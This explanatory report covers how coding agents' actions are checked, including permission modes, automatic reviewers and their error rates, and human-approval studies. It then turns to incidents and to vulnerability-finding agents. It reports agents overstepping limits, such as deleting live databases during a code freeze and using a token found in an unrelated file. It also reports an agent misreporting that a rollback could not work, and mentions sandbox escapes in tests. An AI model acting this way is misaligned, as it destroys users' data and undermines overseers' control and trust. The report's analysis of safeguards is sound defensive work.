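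Releases are an imperfect measure because one may contain a single fix or two hundred, and the study does not cover software that companies build for internal use. However, evidence from app stores supports the same conclusion. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

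At the company that He and colleagues studied, code review came under strain as the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with written comments from human reviewers fell from 39% to 21%.

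*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, also found that the share of pull requests with a human review was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests than for others. A study by He and colleagues found no clear gap of this kind when it compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. At their company, people were reviewing less code overall, including code written without AI.

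## Who approves a coding agent's commands: people, rules and automatic review

A colleague can reject bad code in a pull request, but that review comes too late to stop a command that has already deleted a bookshop's orders. Coding agents therefore need checks before each action. A person can approve every command, fixed rules can allow or forbid certain commands, a sandbox can limit what commands have access to, or a second model can review them. Some people run the agent without any checks.

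### What each check costs the user

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network. For example, before the agent tests the delivery fix, it shows the developer the command `npm test` and the description "Run the test suite". The developer can approve the command once, approve all commands of that form from then on, or refuse. Reviewing these requests takes attention, and the agent waits whenever nobody is there to answer.

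The developer also has to understand what the prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show commands but not their effects. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

Fixed rules remove some prompts. In Claude Code, an allow rule lets a command run without asking, an ask rule always brings up a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the command. The harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrow allow rule. But a rule matches the text of a command, and the same command can often be written in different ways, so Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program. Rules also need upkeep. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health found it tedious to maintain lists of approved commands by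 hand, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic about its customers.

A sandbox limits what commands can reach, not which commands can run, so the developer can let them run without reading each one. A sandbox without network access would stop the bookshop's tests from reaching a live database on another server, but it would also stop the agent from downloading a package it needs. Allowing each new capability in the sandbox, such as network access, takes some configuration.

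With automatic review, a second model decides whether an action may go ahead. This uses extra tokens (the units of text AI companies charge for) and adds a short delay. The second model also makes mistakes, blocking some harmless actions and allowing some harmful ones.

Running an agent without checks takes no time or attention but offers no protection against the agent's mistakes or against planted text. Anthropic recommends it only inside an isolated container or virtual machine. By default, OpenClaw runs on the owner's own computer with almost no checks.

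Claude Code packages these methods as permission modes, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes:

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | Main cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | Answering prompts throughout the run |
| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands within the project | Checking the changes afterwards |
| Plan | Reading and exploring, with no edits until the user approves a plan | Reading the plan |
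| Auto | Nearly everything the automatic reviewer allows | Extra tokens, short delays and the reviewer's mistakes |
| Don't ask | Only what the user approved beforehand | Writing the list, and failed steps when something is missing from it |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Setting up an isolated machine, or accepting the risk |

Deny rules apply in every mode, including the last. Users can also combine a mode with a sandbox.

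### How OpenAI limits Codex for its own staff

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the settings OpenAI used for its own employees in May. A sandbox determines where Codex can write, whether it can use the network and which folders stay protected. Codex needs approval to act outside those limits. A user can approve the action once or approve that type of action for the whole session.

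OpenAI has also turned on Auto-review for these requests. Codex sends the planned action and some recent context to a second agent, which can approve low-risk actions and high-risk actions that the user has authorised clearly enough. Other requests wait for the user's decision.

Codex's network settings let it connect to expected websites without asking, block sites such as the text-sharing site Pastebin, and require approval for unfamiliar ones. Its command rules let engineers' everyday commands, such as viewing a pull request, run outside the sandbox without approval, and can block certain dangerous commands or hold them for review. Administrators set the main requirements, which employees can't override.

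OpenAI also keeps logs of what users asked for, which actions were approved and what each tool returned. Ordinary security logs can show that a program started or a file changed, but not what the user wanted. When Codex does something unusual, an AI system reads the logs and assesses for OpenAI's security team whether it was expected behaviour, a harmless mistake or something that needs escalation.

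Most of the burden of this arrangement falls on administrators, who have to keep the lists up to date as people's work changes. OpenAI describes how it divides the checking but gives no error rates, so readers can't tell how often a bad action gets through.

In these settings, the automatic reviewer handles requests to go beyond an existing sandbox. Claude Code's auto mode doesn't require a sandbox, although Anthropic says one adds protection. Without a sandbox, a command that the reviewer wrongly allows runs with the developer's access.

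### From prompts to automatic review

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file edit and shell command. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic worried about approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they stop reading them. Users' main alternatives were to configure a sandbox or switch the checks off.

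In late March 2026, Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview for Team plan customers. At that stage, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. By August, the approval rate in Manual mode was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most commands are harmless and even a careful reader would approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic has stronger evidence of carelessness: users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. This comparison is imperfect, because a plan contains more to disagree with than a command to run the tests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Software shouldn't treat repeated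 approvals as proof that the user wants the same decision made automatically in future.

Many users had already removed much of the checking themselves. In June 2026, nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written an allow rule for shell commands, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Experienced users were more likely than newcomers to approve everything automatically. Without automatic review, then, many people would realistically have had very little review at all.

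On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, which cover most individual and team customers. Anthropic kept users' existing choices but asked some users whether they wanted to switch. Enterprise customers and people who used Claude through a cloud provider stayed on Manual mode for a few more weeks. On 25 and 28 September, Anthropic made auto mode the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan and provider. On 22 October, it said it would make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

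Administrators can turn auto mode off, and sessions at organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in Manual mode. Since mid-October, runs that a script starts with no person present have also started in Manual mode, unless the developer sets another mode. If such a run is in Manual mode, actions that need approval fail unless the developer has provided another way to approve them.

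### What the automatic reviewer checks

Auto mode sends only some actions to the reviewer. Claude Code first applies the user's rules, except allow rules broad enough to let any code run. It then reads files and edits ordinary files inside the project without review, because the developer can undo edits through version control. Most other actions go to the reviewer, including most shell commands and requests to outside services.

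In the design Anthropic described in March, the review has two stages. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. A slower second stage runs only if the first flags the action, and reasons about whether to allow it.

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's CLAUDE.md file. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might give a persuasive but mistaken reason for a dangerous command. It also does not receive the text that tools return, so a planted instruction on a web page can't influence it directly. These omissions can also leave it without facts it needs. If the agent deletes a job with a certain ID, the reviewer can't always tell whether the ID came from a search or the model made it up.

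By default, the automatic reviewer blocks production releases, mass deletion of cloud storage and sending sensitive data outside the project. It allows the agent to install packages the project already lists and to push to most branches of the current repository. The agent can therefore fix the bookshop's delivery rule, push the branch and open a pull request without a permission prompt. The reviewer should block a command to release the change to the live shop, unless the developer has clearly asked for it.

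When a command is blocked, the agent receives a reason and usually tries a safer route or asks the user. A wrong block therefore usually leads to one extra attempt and doesn't end the run. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user for approval.

Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the reviewer should block a push it would otherwise allow. But Anthropic warns that compaction can remove that message, so a deny rule is safer. Permission has to be more specific. To authorise a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the shared server, the user has to name the branch as well as write "you can force-push".

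### One dangerous command among 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to compare people with the automatic reviewer. The testers did coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the command never ran.

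The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer alone would have stopped. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. So inattentive people would have added little protection, particularly against the commands the reviewer missed.

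Testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as the prompts added up, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue probably explains the drop, though people who got through 50 prompts may also have been faster clickers from the start. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, proposes the same pattern as a hypothesis for others to test.

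The testers had little at stake, because the code wasn't theirs and a bad approval could not delete their work or get them into trouble with an employer. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and even the early figure of 17% was low. The low stakes may explain part of the gap between the testers and the reviewer, but stakes would have to make an enormous difference to explain all of it.

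Anthropic was also testing its own product, shortly before making it the default. Its account doesn't list the commands or explain how it chose them. If they resembled the cases Anthropic had used to develop the reviewer, the 89% figure would be too high for dangerous commands in general. The experiment also didn't measure how often either side would have blocked harmless commands.

An independent study suggests that people can do much better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who decided on each action individually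 blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far.

In a second group, a model approved some actions and sent the rest to the participant. The model sent all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved nearly half of them, so the group blocked 53.9%. Participants in a third group wrote their own standing rules and blocked about 40%. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw.

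Participants in Yan's study saw at most 18 plain-language prompts, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among many ordinary ones. Anthropic's 13.6% therefore isn't a fixed limit on human attention, but it comes from conditions closer to those of a long coding session. Yan's second group also shows that people can answer poorly even when a reviewer sends them exactly the right questions.

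### 0.4% wrongly blocked, 17% missed

Anthropic's March figures are less favorable to the automatic reviewer. When the company ran it on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' use of Claude Code, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls, or about one in 250.

Anthropic also tested the reviewer on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. The reviewer missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

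Used alone, the fast first stage missed only 6.6% of overreaching actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage removed most of the wrong blocks but let more overreaching actions through. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because constant interruptions would lead people to go back to running the agent without checks. The company has since moved the reviewer to a newer model and given it more information about the project, so its current error rates may differ.

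Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt carefully. The August experiment is consistent with this, since it compared the reviewer with people as they usually behave. Outside testers have also stress-tested the reviewer, and Anthropic used their findings to strengthen it.

### "Clean up old branches"

The reviewer's hardest task is deciding what the user has agreed to. In an example adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them.

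Deleting branches was clearly related to the request, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The user also didn't say what counted as old. Old branches could be those the team had already merged, or any that nobody had touched for six months, including one with a colleague's unfinished work.

Anthropic instructs the reviewer to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to clean up branches does not authorise deleting a whole batch. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, a user who writes "clean up the PR" has not agreed to a force-push, and approval of one action doesn't cover a similar one later. Anthropic tried changing the instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

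Making the reviewer stricter would also make it block things that users had plainly asked for. This happened when Anthropic tried a version that saw only the agent's tool calls and none of the user's messages, although that version missed the fewest dangerous actions.

Unclear requests defeat other companies' reviewers too. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent that uses Alibaba's Qwen models. They gave each agent 128 tasks that involved cleaning up branches, deleting old files, cancelling jobs or restarting services. An answer key defined what the agent was allowed to change. They then added a sentence to each request that stated its limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

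| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures for the original requests come from a repeat test. When the agents first ran the tasks, the reviewers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions respectively. The Claude Code figures are based on only 24 such actions, which helps explain why its approval rate rose from 54% to 67% in the repeat test.

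These failure rates partly reflect rules that no reviewer could have known. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, though a cautious reviewer might have blocked them because the request was vague. Using a stronger model didn't reduce the number of misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and the harness counts a refusal as a block. The stronger model also blocked far more legitimate actions.

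Stating the limits in an extra sentence reduced both kinds of error. When the agents repeated all the tasks with that sentence added, none proposed an out-of-scope action. Yang and colleagues wrote the sentences from the answer key, so ordinary users, who may not think of every limit, will probably see a smaller improvement. Still, a user can remove most of the doubt in a few extra seconds by typing "delete the branches on my laptop that are already merged" instead of "clean up old branches".

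Human approval can help here because the user knows which branches they meant, while the reviewer can only infer this from the conversation. But it helps only if the user reads the approval prompt, which is more likely when there are few prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests that agents confirm the goal and its limits before they start. Auto mode instead encourages Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions. In the bookshop, this makes the agent more likely to settle the discount rule without asking the developer.

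### Flagged sessions, and when people return to manual review

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It reviewed sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. For each session, a model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

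Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found that auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity it tested.

This doesn't prove that auto mode prevented the harm, because people chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the task. Vorwerck's interviews suggest that some did. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, turns off auto mode when working on production systems and checks each tool call by hand. Sessions like these give the agent more opportunities to do serious damage, so manual approval could have a worse record than auto mode even if it made each session safer.

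The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more trivial problems in auto mode, the share of serious ones would fall even if auto mode were no safer. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind it examined. The comparison is consistent with the testers' experiment, which is better evidence because people and the reviewer judged the same commands.

The same problem affects Anthropic's claim that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. The most active developers may have adopted auto mode first.

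The engineers Vorwerck interviewed limit what they leave to automatic review. Kai Zhou, at the autonomous-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding and once left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. But he checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' pull requests before they go out. Some Nuro engineers also block the most dangerous commands with deny rules. At Garner Health, Evan Magnussen has set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Like the people who let agents draft their email, he and Zhou make the final decision themselves when the result will reach someone else.

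## Deleted databases and a cloud outage: coding agents with more access than anyone intended

Coding agents deleted live business databases in July 2025 and April 2026, and press reports blamed another agent for a disruption at Amazon in December 2025. In all three cases, the agent could change a live system because it had more access than its users realised.

### Replit: one database for testing and live use

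Replit is an online service where people can run apps and build them by describing them to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with Replit. On 18 July the agent deleted the app's database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. Like Summer Yue's instruction to wait, the freeze existed only as text given to the model, and Replit had no setting to enforce it.

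The agent could reach the live records without looking for a credential. Replit had connected it to a database so that it could build and test the app, but the live version used the same database, which Lemkin's team had never imagined.

Afterwards the agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work. He tried one anyway, and it restored the records on 19 July, according to Particle.news' *Replit CEO Apologizes and Rolls Out Guardrails After AI Deleted Production Database*. The Stack (2025) notes that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollbacks. It also doubts that "production", which usually means a live system that customers depend on, is the right word for an app Lemkin was building to try out Replit. Whether the app counts as production affects how serious the loss was, but not how the agent was able to cause it.

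Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and began giving each app separate development and production databases. Replit now says in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database and can read its data only through a read-only copy. When the user publishes a new version, the agent's changes to the structure of the development database carry over to the production database. Replit flags any changes that could delete data and applies them only if the user approves. It can also restore an entire production database within seven days of its deletion.

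### PocketOS: a token made for web addresses

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its data with Railway, a company that hosts apps and databases. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes.

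Jer Crane, the company's founder, described what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage. It found a token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to send Railway the deletion request. Nine seconds later, the production database on that volume was gone, along with the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

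Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services, but Railway accepted it for any operation on the account. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has unlimited power. But Mahmoud Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could already create tokens for a single workspace or project. He concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

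Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars. Railway recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

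Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems, already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours before erasing them. Deletions requested through its API, the interface for other programs, took effect immediately. Railway's support staff knew about this difference. Another customer had lost a volume through the API on 13 April, and an employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such deletions were immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups.

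### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

Both agents' apologies made headlines. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty, and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". The PocketOS agent listed the safety rules it had broken, and Crane presented the list as the agent "on the record".

A model writes this kind of explanation after the event, from the text in its prompt. By then the prompt includes news of the damage and often an angry question, so the model is likely to apologize whether or not it identifies the cause. The Replit agent admitted its error "when pushed", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. The agent was also wrong about the rollback, a simple matter of fact, which is a good reason to doubt its account of its own motives. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he should have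 challenged what the agent told him.

A more useful detail in the PocketOS statement is that the agent had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This fits the facts, but the model could have inferred it from the outcome. One of the rules it said it had broken, as Crane quotes it, forbids destructive Git commands, but the deletion was a request to Railway, not a Git command. The deletion request and the token's permissions are better evidence because they show what happened and why Railway allowed it, and neither depends on the model's account.

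### Kiro: an engineer's permissions at Amazon

On 20 February 2026, the Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour disruption at AWS, the company's cloud business. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let an agent resolve an issue without intervening, according to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*. Kiro reportedly chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The disruption affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China.

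Amazon confirmed a disruption to Cost Explorer in one region and blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It acknowledged that AI tools were involved but called this "a coincidence", The Decoder reports. In its public reply, Amazon did not mention a deletion or say how long the disruption lasted. Those details come from the newspaper's sources, because AWS never published its internal report, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

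Kiro acted with the permissions of the engineer using it, which Amazon told the Financial Times were "broader" than expected. Major changes normally need approval from several people, but the extra permissions let Kiro go ahead without it, according to Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon's AWS*. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Financial Times also reported a second incident. Amazon denies that it affected AWS, and too little is public to tell whether it did.

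### Agent error or permission error

Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. This is partly right, because in all three incidents suitable limits on access would have blocked the damage whatever the model produced, and a badly written script with the same access could have done as much harm.

"User error" is a poor description of the Replit case, however. Replit had connected the agent to live data, and Lemkin had misconfigured no permissions and had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing. At PocketOS, Crane left a powerful token in a file, but Railway itself said its design made that mistake easy.

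Amazon's critics argue that excess permissions are common, but that an agent with them causes damage a person would probably have avoided. Docker, which sells tools for isolating software, writes that AWS gave Kiro a human operator's permissions in a system that had relied on a colleague asking "are you sure?" to prevent mistakes.

The PocketOS incident is the best evidence for this view. A developer who hit a login problem in staging would have had little reason to search unrelated files for a token and use it to delete a storage volume. Crane knew what the token was for, but the agent had only the file containing it. Abdelwahab observes that people know production and staging are different even when the API treats them alike, while an agent often doesn't. He has a commercial reason to blame the agent, but the sequence of events supports him here. The token's excess permissions had caused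 no known harm until the agent found and used it.

It is less clear whether an experienced person would have seen the danger in the Kiro case. Engineers routinely rebuild environments to repair them, and one in a hurry might have rebuilt the wrong environment. Outsiders can't tell without the internal report.

There are also no public figures on how often people with the same access cause similar damage. Amazon said in February that it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon held a meeting in March about several outages, and that internal documents described a "trend of incidents" linked to "Gen-AI assisted changes" among other factors. These incidents make it harder to dismiss the AI's involvement in December as a coincidence, but they don't show that agents acting alone are worse than engineers, because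 the changes may include code that people had reviewed.

The agent chose the action that caused the damage, and its permissions allowed it. A company can fix permissions more reliably than an agent's choices, but Amazon's explanation omits how much the right level of access depends on who is using it. Permissions that are tolerable for an experienced engineer may be too broad for an agent working under that engineer's login.

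### Which safeguards would have worked

| Safeguard | Replit | PocketOS | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Only if the agent had lost write access during the freeze | Yes, with a token that could change only domains | Probably, since the change would have needed other people's approval |
| Separate test and production systems | Yes | No, because the token worked in both | Unclear |
| Confirmation by a person | Probably | Probably | Probably |
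| Independent backups | No, but a rollback restored the data within about a day | No, but a recent copy elsewhere would have sped up recovery | No, and reports mention no lost data |

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. DoltHub (2025), a database company, recommends creating a separate database user for an agent instead of giving it full control. In its example, the agent has every privilege on one database and none on the others. This setup would not have protected Lemkin's records, because they were in the one database the agent needed for its work.

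Railway's narrower tokens might not have saved PocketOS either. Abdelwahab says workspace and project tokens limit how much of an account a program can reach, but he doesn't mention any limit on what it can do there. A token for managing the live project's domains might still have been able to delete that project's storage. Crane asks for tokens that owners can also restrict by operation, which would have solved the problem.

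Railway now steers users towards its MCP server, where they sign in through a browser and choose which projects an agent can reach. Its tokens are short-lived and don't stay on the user's disk, so an agent can't find one in an old file. The choice of projects still matters, because an agent with access to the live project could make a mistake there even without finding a token.

Keeping test systems separate from live ones, as Replit now does, protects live data from experiments, but only if the credentials are separate too. PocketOS had a staging environment, but a single token gave access to both staging and live systems. Trying Kiro's repair on a test copy might have revealed the problem, but it isn't clear from the public accounts whether AWS had one that resembled the live service.

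Confirmation requires a person to approve an irreversible action before it happens. The service that holds the data should enforce it, because an agent can bypass a check in its own harness by calling the service directly. The agent must also be unable to approve the request itself, so asking for the word "delete" to be typed is not enough. Crane suggests approval by text message or email. The table entry for confirmation is "probably" because people may approve a dangerous request anyway, as most of Anthropic's testers did. A rare message that names the live database should be harder to overlook.

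A delay like Railway's doesn't depend on anyone reading a prompt. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so under the current rules he could have undone it almost immediately. The delay is less useful when nobody notices the loss for several days, as can happen with a database that people rarely open.

A backup is independent if whatever destroys the original can't also destroy the copy. PocketOS's backups weren't independent because they shared a volume with the data. Railway also kept offsite copies for disasters, but PocketOS couldn't restore those itself and had to wait for Railway. If PocketOS had stored a nightly copy with another company, under a credential the agent couldn't reach, it would have lost at most a day's bookings and could have begun restoring the rest on Friday afternoon.

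## Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing: an agent that searches software for flaws

An agent that looks for security flaws needs much less access than the agents that deleted live databases. It can do most of its work on a copy of the software, and it produces a report. People then have to check the report and repair the flaw, which is the hard part.

### From a suspicion to a report

Suppose the bookshop's website uses a free, open-source library to resize pictures of book covers. A vulnerability-discovery agent starts with a copy of the library's code on an isolated machine and reads it, as Claude Code does before fixing a bug. It then forms a hypothesis, perhaps that a certain kind of damaged picture might make the library fail, and runs the copy to check. If nothing goes wrong, the agent can drop the hypothesis or revise it. If the library fails as predicted, the agent writes a report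 explaining the problem, how to reproduce it and how serious it seems, sometimes with a suggested fix. A security researcher may check the report before it goes to the library's maintainer, who decides what to do about it.

If someone asks a chatbot whether twenty lines of this code are safe, it can give an opinion on those lines. But it can't see the rest of the library, which may already reject damaged pictures, and it can't run the code to find out.

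A search for known flaws works more like a retrieval tool. It compares the library's version number with a public catalogue, such as the list of CVEs, and alerts the bookshop to update if there is a match. This is quick and cheap, but it finds only flaws that have already been reported. Other scanners look for patterns of code that have caused problems before. Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanner, reads the source code and traces how data moves through it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*. The bookshop benefits from both catalogue searches and agents, because a flaw that an agent finds this month may be in the catalogue next month.

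Running the code helps the agent check whether it is right, as tests do in ordinary programming. But a crash shows only that something broke, not that an attacker could gain from it or that anyone would ever give the library such a picture. Those judgements depend on how people use the software and what its maintainers promise, and they cause much of the disagreement about these agents.

The agents have improved quickly. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. OpenAI launched a similar agent, Aardvark, in late 2025, and Amazon and Microsoft use such agents internally, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic adds AI vulnerability scanning to Claude Code*.

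### Project Glasswing from April to November 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not release to the public because of the model's ability to find vulnerabilities. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could search their own software for vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable model. The programme began with about 50 partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Cisco.

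After the first month, those partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

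Anthropic expanded the programme to about 150 more organisations on 2 June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that these organisations came from 15 countries and from industries such as power, healthcare and communications.

Mythos 5 replaced the preview on 9 June, alongside Fable 5, a version with more safeguards for general use. Since August, Mythos 5 has also scanned code for companies that use Claude Security. These customers receive the findings but have no direct access to the model (The Next Web, *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds*, 2026). Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic reported that 5.2 was better at finding vulnerabilities and escaped from sandboxes less often in controlled tests (Kovacs, *Anthropic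 Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026). Fewer escapes matter because the method depends on the agent's experiments staying inside the isolated copy.

Some security experts doubt that Mythos was as big an advance as Anthropic suggested. In June, Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, called the launch "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities (Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). According to SecurityWeek, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, concluded in May that the hype was "primarily marketing" because he saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

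The best evidence on the other side comes from outside Anthropic. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep cyberattacks, though carrying out an attack is a different skill from finding flaws, if a related one. Mozilla's tenfold increase is more directly relevant, but it compares two versions of a browser and perhaps two levels of effort. Stenberg (2026) acknowledged in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that other AI tools had already examined curl's code and prompted between two and three hundred fixes in the previous eight to ten months. This limits his evidence, because a new model had less left to find there than in most software.

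### What Anthropic counts as a finding

Besides giving partners access, Anthropic uses its models to search open-source software itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of that work, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the terms. These were the figures on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw the models produced, before anyone checked it |
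| Reviewed | 6,376 | One of six outside security firms examined the finding |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | The firm judged the bug real, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer was unlikely to fix it |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Anthropic sent 3,225 of these directly, without the firms' check |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainer replied |
| Patched | 629 | The project released a fix after receiving the report, though users may not have installed it |

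So Anthropic has not found 37,966 confirmed vulnerabilities. Most entries in the first row are suspicions that nobody outside the company has examined.

An impressive 94.2% of reviewed findings proved valid, but only about a sixth of the candidates were reviewed. Anthropic prioritizes findings of high and critical severity, so the reviewed ones are probably not a random sample. The rate also doesn't measure how many flaws deserve a security fix, since the valid findings include bugs outside what a project tries to protect against.

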